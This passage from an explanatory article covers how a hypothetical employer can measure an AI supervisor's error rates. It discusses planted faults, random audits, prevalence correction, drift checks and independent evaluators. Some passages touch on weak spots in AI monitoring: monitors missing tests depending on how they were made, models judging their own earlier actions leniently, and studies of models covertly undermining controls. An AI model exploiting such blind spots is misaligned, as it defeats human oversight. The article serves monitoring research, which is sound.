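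A small test proves little. A supervisor that catches 90% of faults has a 39% chance of catching at least 19 out of 20, so that result can't show that its detection rate is 95%. To compare two supervisors with detection rates p₁ and p₂, using separate sets of faults, the employer needs roughly

faults for each supervisor = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. For rates of 90% and 95%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 faulty cases for each supervisor. About 240 cases are enough to test a single supervisor against a fixed standard of 90%. If both supervisors check the same faults, the number could fall to about 155, but only if the better one catches every fault the other catches.

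Planting faults in applications takes much less time than finding natural ones. If 1% of applications contain a serious fault, people would have to read about 43,000 applications to find 430 faults, which would take nearly 3,600 hours at five minutes per application.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

The detection rate for planted faults is a good guide to how well a supervisor detects real faults only if both kinds are about equally hard to find. A deleted degree is easy to find because a fixed rule can detect an empty field. But nobody would think of planting an error like the misreading of Agnieszka Nowak's *licencjat* without already knowing about it.

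AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of test cases, depending on how the testers made them.

Who made the error also matters. Khullar and colleagues found that models judge an action more leniently when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own. A test that uses errors written by a person or another model may therefore make self-review look stricter than it is.

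The employer can make its test more realistic by collecting real faults from complaints and random samples, and planting variations of them. It could also run an older, weaker reading agent on the same CVs and ask recruiters to pick out its mistakes. These would be natural errors, though the current agent's remaining mistakes are probably subtler. The employer can then compare the detection rates for planted and real faults. If the supervisor catches 95% of the planted faults but only 12 of 20 real ones, the planted faults are too easy to catch.

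### Reading a random sample

At AI companies, people usually examine the cases a monitor has flagged, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. This measures what share of the flags are correct but not how many problems the monitor missed, so people also need to read cases it passed.

If faults are rare, recruiters need to read many unflagged applications. In the earlier example, a supervisor with a 98% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate flagged 593 of the week's 10,000 applications, 98 of them correctly. Suppose recruiters read 300 of the 9,407 unflagged applications and find no faults. Up to 1% of the unflagged applications, or 94, could still be faulty. If 94 were, the supervisor would have caught only 98 of 192 faults, a detection rate of 51%. To show that the rate is at least 90%, recruiters would have to read about 2,600 unflagged applications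 over several weeks without finding a fault.

Planting errors is the practical way to measure the detection rate for rare faults. A random sample is better for measuring the false alarm rate, and it can expose errors that nobody thought to plant.

A sample can also show whether a supervisor exaggerates or understates a problem. In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 1,698 texts about homelessness, from sources such as social media and council meetings, which three trained people had also labelled. On average, the models overstated the share of texts expressing local opposition to housing or shelters by 11.5 percentage points. The people found such opposition in only 42 texts, or about 2.5%, so the average model made it look more than five times as common as it was. The models understated the share of texts containing factual claims by an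 average of 30.5 points.

The excess for local opposition ranged from 2.4 points for Grok 4 to 27.4 for the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Many of the false alarms came from texts that mentioned housing or asked a question without opposing anything. Karr and colleagues recommend regular audits against human labels before anyone acts on the models' figures. But human labels are also uncertain, and all three people agreed on only 78% of them. The invented employer should have two recruiters independently label some of the same applications to find out how often they disagree.

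### Estimating the fault rate from flags

If an employer knows its supervisor's error rates, it can estimate how common faults are from the number of flags. Flags come from faulty cases that the supervisor catches and sound cases that it wrongly flags:

flag rate = fault rate × detection rate + (1 − fault rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the fault rate gives

fault rate = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

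Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and adds a way to calculate the uncertainty of the corrected estimate.

In the example, the supervisor flagged 5.93% of the applications. The estimated fault rate depends on the error rates that the employer puts into the formula:

| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated fault rate |
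|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 98% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 6% | Below zero |

An error of eight percentage points in the detection rate barely changes the estimate, but an error of half a point in the false alarm rate halves it, because almost all the applications are sound and most of the flags are false alarms. The true value can't be negative, so an estimate below zero means that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

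The employer therefore needs to know the false alarm rate very precisely. To estimate the 1% fault rate to within half a percentage point, it would need the supervisor's verdicts on about 8,300 applications that people had confirmed as sound, according to Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty. Recruiters could get an equally precise estimate by reading about 1,500 randomly chosen applications and counting the faults.

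The correction is not worth the work here for a single estimate. It is more useful if the employer can measure the supervisor's error rates once and use them every week. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the fault rate changes, as long as those error rates stay the same.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A better way to get a single estimate is to combine human labels with the supervisor's flags. Suppose recruiters read 1,500 random applications and find 15 faulty ones, while the supervisor flags 89 of the same 1,500. The supervisor has overstated the fault rate by 74 / 1,500, or 4.93 percentage points. It flags 5.93% of all 10,000 applications, so subtracting the overstatement gives an estimated fault rate of 1.0%.

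Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. A refined version gives the flags less weight when they predict real faults poorly, so with the best weight the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much such a method can save. For any method that is right on average and uses only the labels and verdicts,

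fewest labels needed with a judge = (1 − ρ²) × labels needed without one

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it evaluates. Such a judge can therefore save at most half of the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

This limit applies to the supervisor in the example. The reading agent gets 99% of applications right, while only about 95% of the supervisor's verdicts are correct, because it raises false alarms. ρ² is only about 0.15, so the flags would reduce the number of applications recruiters must read from 1,500 to about 1,270.

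A less sensitive supervisor can save more labels. At the highest threshold in the earlier example, the supervisor caught only 70% of faults but wrongly flagged just 0.1% of sound applications. Its verdicts would be correct 99.6% of the time, more often than the reading agent is right, and using them could save about 61% of the labels. So the best setting for estimating how common faults are may be poor for catching them.

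Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, a judge could save more than half of the labels only when it was a leading model judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In many other cases, the savings were well below half. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of model. It allows larger savings when checking the work is much easier than doing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

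### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

The limit applies only to methods that are right on average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method called constrained maximum likelihood estimation, which allows a small bias so that its estimates vary less by chance.

The method starts with a small set of cases that both people and the judge have labelled, and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts. It uses the small set to work out plausible ranges for the judge's error rates. Suppose recruiters label 400 applications, and the supervisor flags 36 of the 40 faulty ones and 18 of the 360 sound ones. The detection rate is then probably between 82% and 94%, and the false alarm rate between 4% and 7%. (These are 75% credible intervals, which the researchers used, so each has about a one in four chance of not containing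 the true rate.)

A program then searches for the fault rate, detection rate and false alarm rate that together make the observed labels and verdicts most likely, considering only error rates within those ranges. This prevents an unlucky sample from producing an estimate based on implausible error rates. The ranges become narrower with more labels.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot answers. Its mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimates and the true rate) was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, roughly the improvement that 10% more human labels would bring. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates for each group reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels.

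If the true error rates lie outside the ranges, the estimate will be biased. The researchers show that when the error rates are set to fixed values, more data doesn't remove this bias, so a method without constraints does better once there is enough data. They also show that an incorrect false alarm rate causes most of the bias when faults are rare. The mathematical analysis doesn't fully cover the ranges that the method uses in practice, and the method handles only yes-or-no verdicts. It is a useful improvement for an employer with a few hundred labels, but it still needs those labels.

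### Testing again after a change

A supervisor's error rates can change when its provider updates the model or somebody edits its instructions. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a related problem, which is that specially trained judges may have to judge newer models than those they trained on.

Changing the worker agent can also affect the supervisor's error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how well two judges could tell right answers from wrong ones. Each judge's score was the share of right answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a similar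 gap. The gaps were much smaller on mathematics questions.

The correction can therefore do harm if the employer measures a supervisor's error rates with one worker agent and uses them for another. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, the corrected results ranked the less accurate model as the better one with high confidence. An employer that replaces its reading agent should measure the supervisor's error rates again before using the flags to judge whether the new agent is better.

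To find drift, the employer can keep a fixed set of cases with known answers and rerun it after each change, and should compare the verdicts case by case. Suppose the supervisor catches 470 of 500 planted faults before a change to its instructions and 455 afterwards. If the two tests used different faults, this drop could be due to chance. But suppose they used the same faults, and the supervisor now misses 20 that it used to catch and catches only 5 that it used to miss. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about once in 250 tests.

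The employer should also rerun the set without changing anything, to see how much the verdicts vary on their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that the result of its own test suite usually moved by at most one case between such runs, although it didn't study the variation in detail.

The weekly number of flags can provide an early warning at no extra cost. If the supervisor normally flags about 593 applications, chance alone would typically change the total by about 24, so 700 flags would need an explanation. The pipeline may be making more errors, the supervisor may have become stricter, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The fixed set helps separate these causes because a stricter supervisor will also flag more of the sound cases in that set.

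The fixed set of test cases becomes less useful over time. Developers who keep adjusting the supervisor until it passes may improve its results only on those cases, and the set won't include new kinds of error. The employer should therefore add recent cases from its random samples and hide some of them from the developers.

### Who checks the checkers?

All these tests need a source of correct answers. If that source is another LLM judge, the employer has to ask how reliable that judge is, and it may make the same mistakes as the supervisor.

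Some researchers who study AI judges also rely on AI models to check their results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues that developers should surround LLM judges with deterministic checks. In its main test of code quality, human experts scored 15 of the 54 folders of code, and a model calibrated against the experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is with another model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what judges need to see, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint pointed to the right passage, and no person audited its decisions. The researchers acknowledge this and give more weight to the results that don't depend on the small model.

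In practice, fixed rules can end the regress because a person can read a rule and test it directly. If a rule says that a rejection can't go to anyone with a score of 70 or more, no further judge has to interpret it. The threshold may still be wrong or the score unfair, and the rule can't catch faults that its author didn't foresee.

People can also end the chain of supervisors checking supervisors by reviewing samples themselves. Each level has less to check. For example, recruiters might check 300 of the 10,000 applications, and a specialist in foreign qualifications might check 30 of those 300. The recruiters and the specialist could still make the same mistake, such as not recognising a Polish *licencjat* as a degree.

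### Outside evaluators

The people who build or buy a supervisor usually want it to pass its tests, which is a reason to have somebody else run them. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only a finished model is not enough, partly because the risks depend on things such as whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it uses agents.

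In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn described Apollo's proposal for testing a developer's claims about its monitors. Three of the six claims are that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that they are trusted. The first two of these correspond to coverage and detection rate, the two factors in the miss rate.

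Apollo has also announced a four-month pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. This is narrower than a full test of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which should help outsiders judge how much the findings prove.

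Outside evaluators may have conflicts of interest too. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern and that have no other significant business with those companies. It also calls for them to have full editorial control and pay that doesn't depend on what they find. The letter recommends using several evaluation organisations and publishing their disagreements. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that include the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

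Even independent evaluators need the right access, enough time and some influence over the company's decisions. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little without these. Evaluators may also need AI to read the records, as METR did at OpenAI, in which case they have to test their own analysis agents too. They can't simply apply an established standard, because many monitoring techniques are new and, as AISI notes, their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

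The hypothetical employer is unlikely to get this kind of access to the company that supplies its models. It could still hire an auditor to draw the random samples, plant faults without warning the staff who run the supervisors, and report the miss rate to someone who can stop the pipeline.
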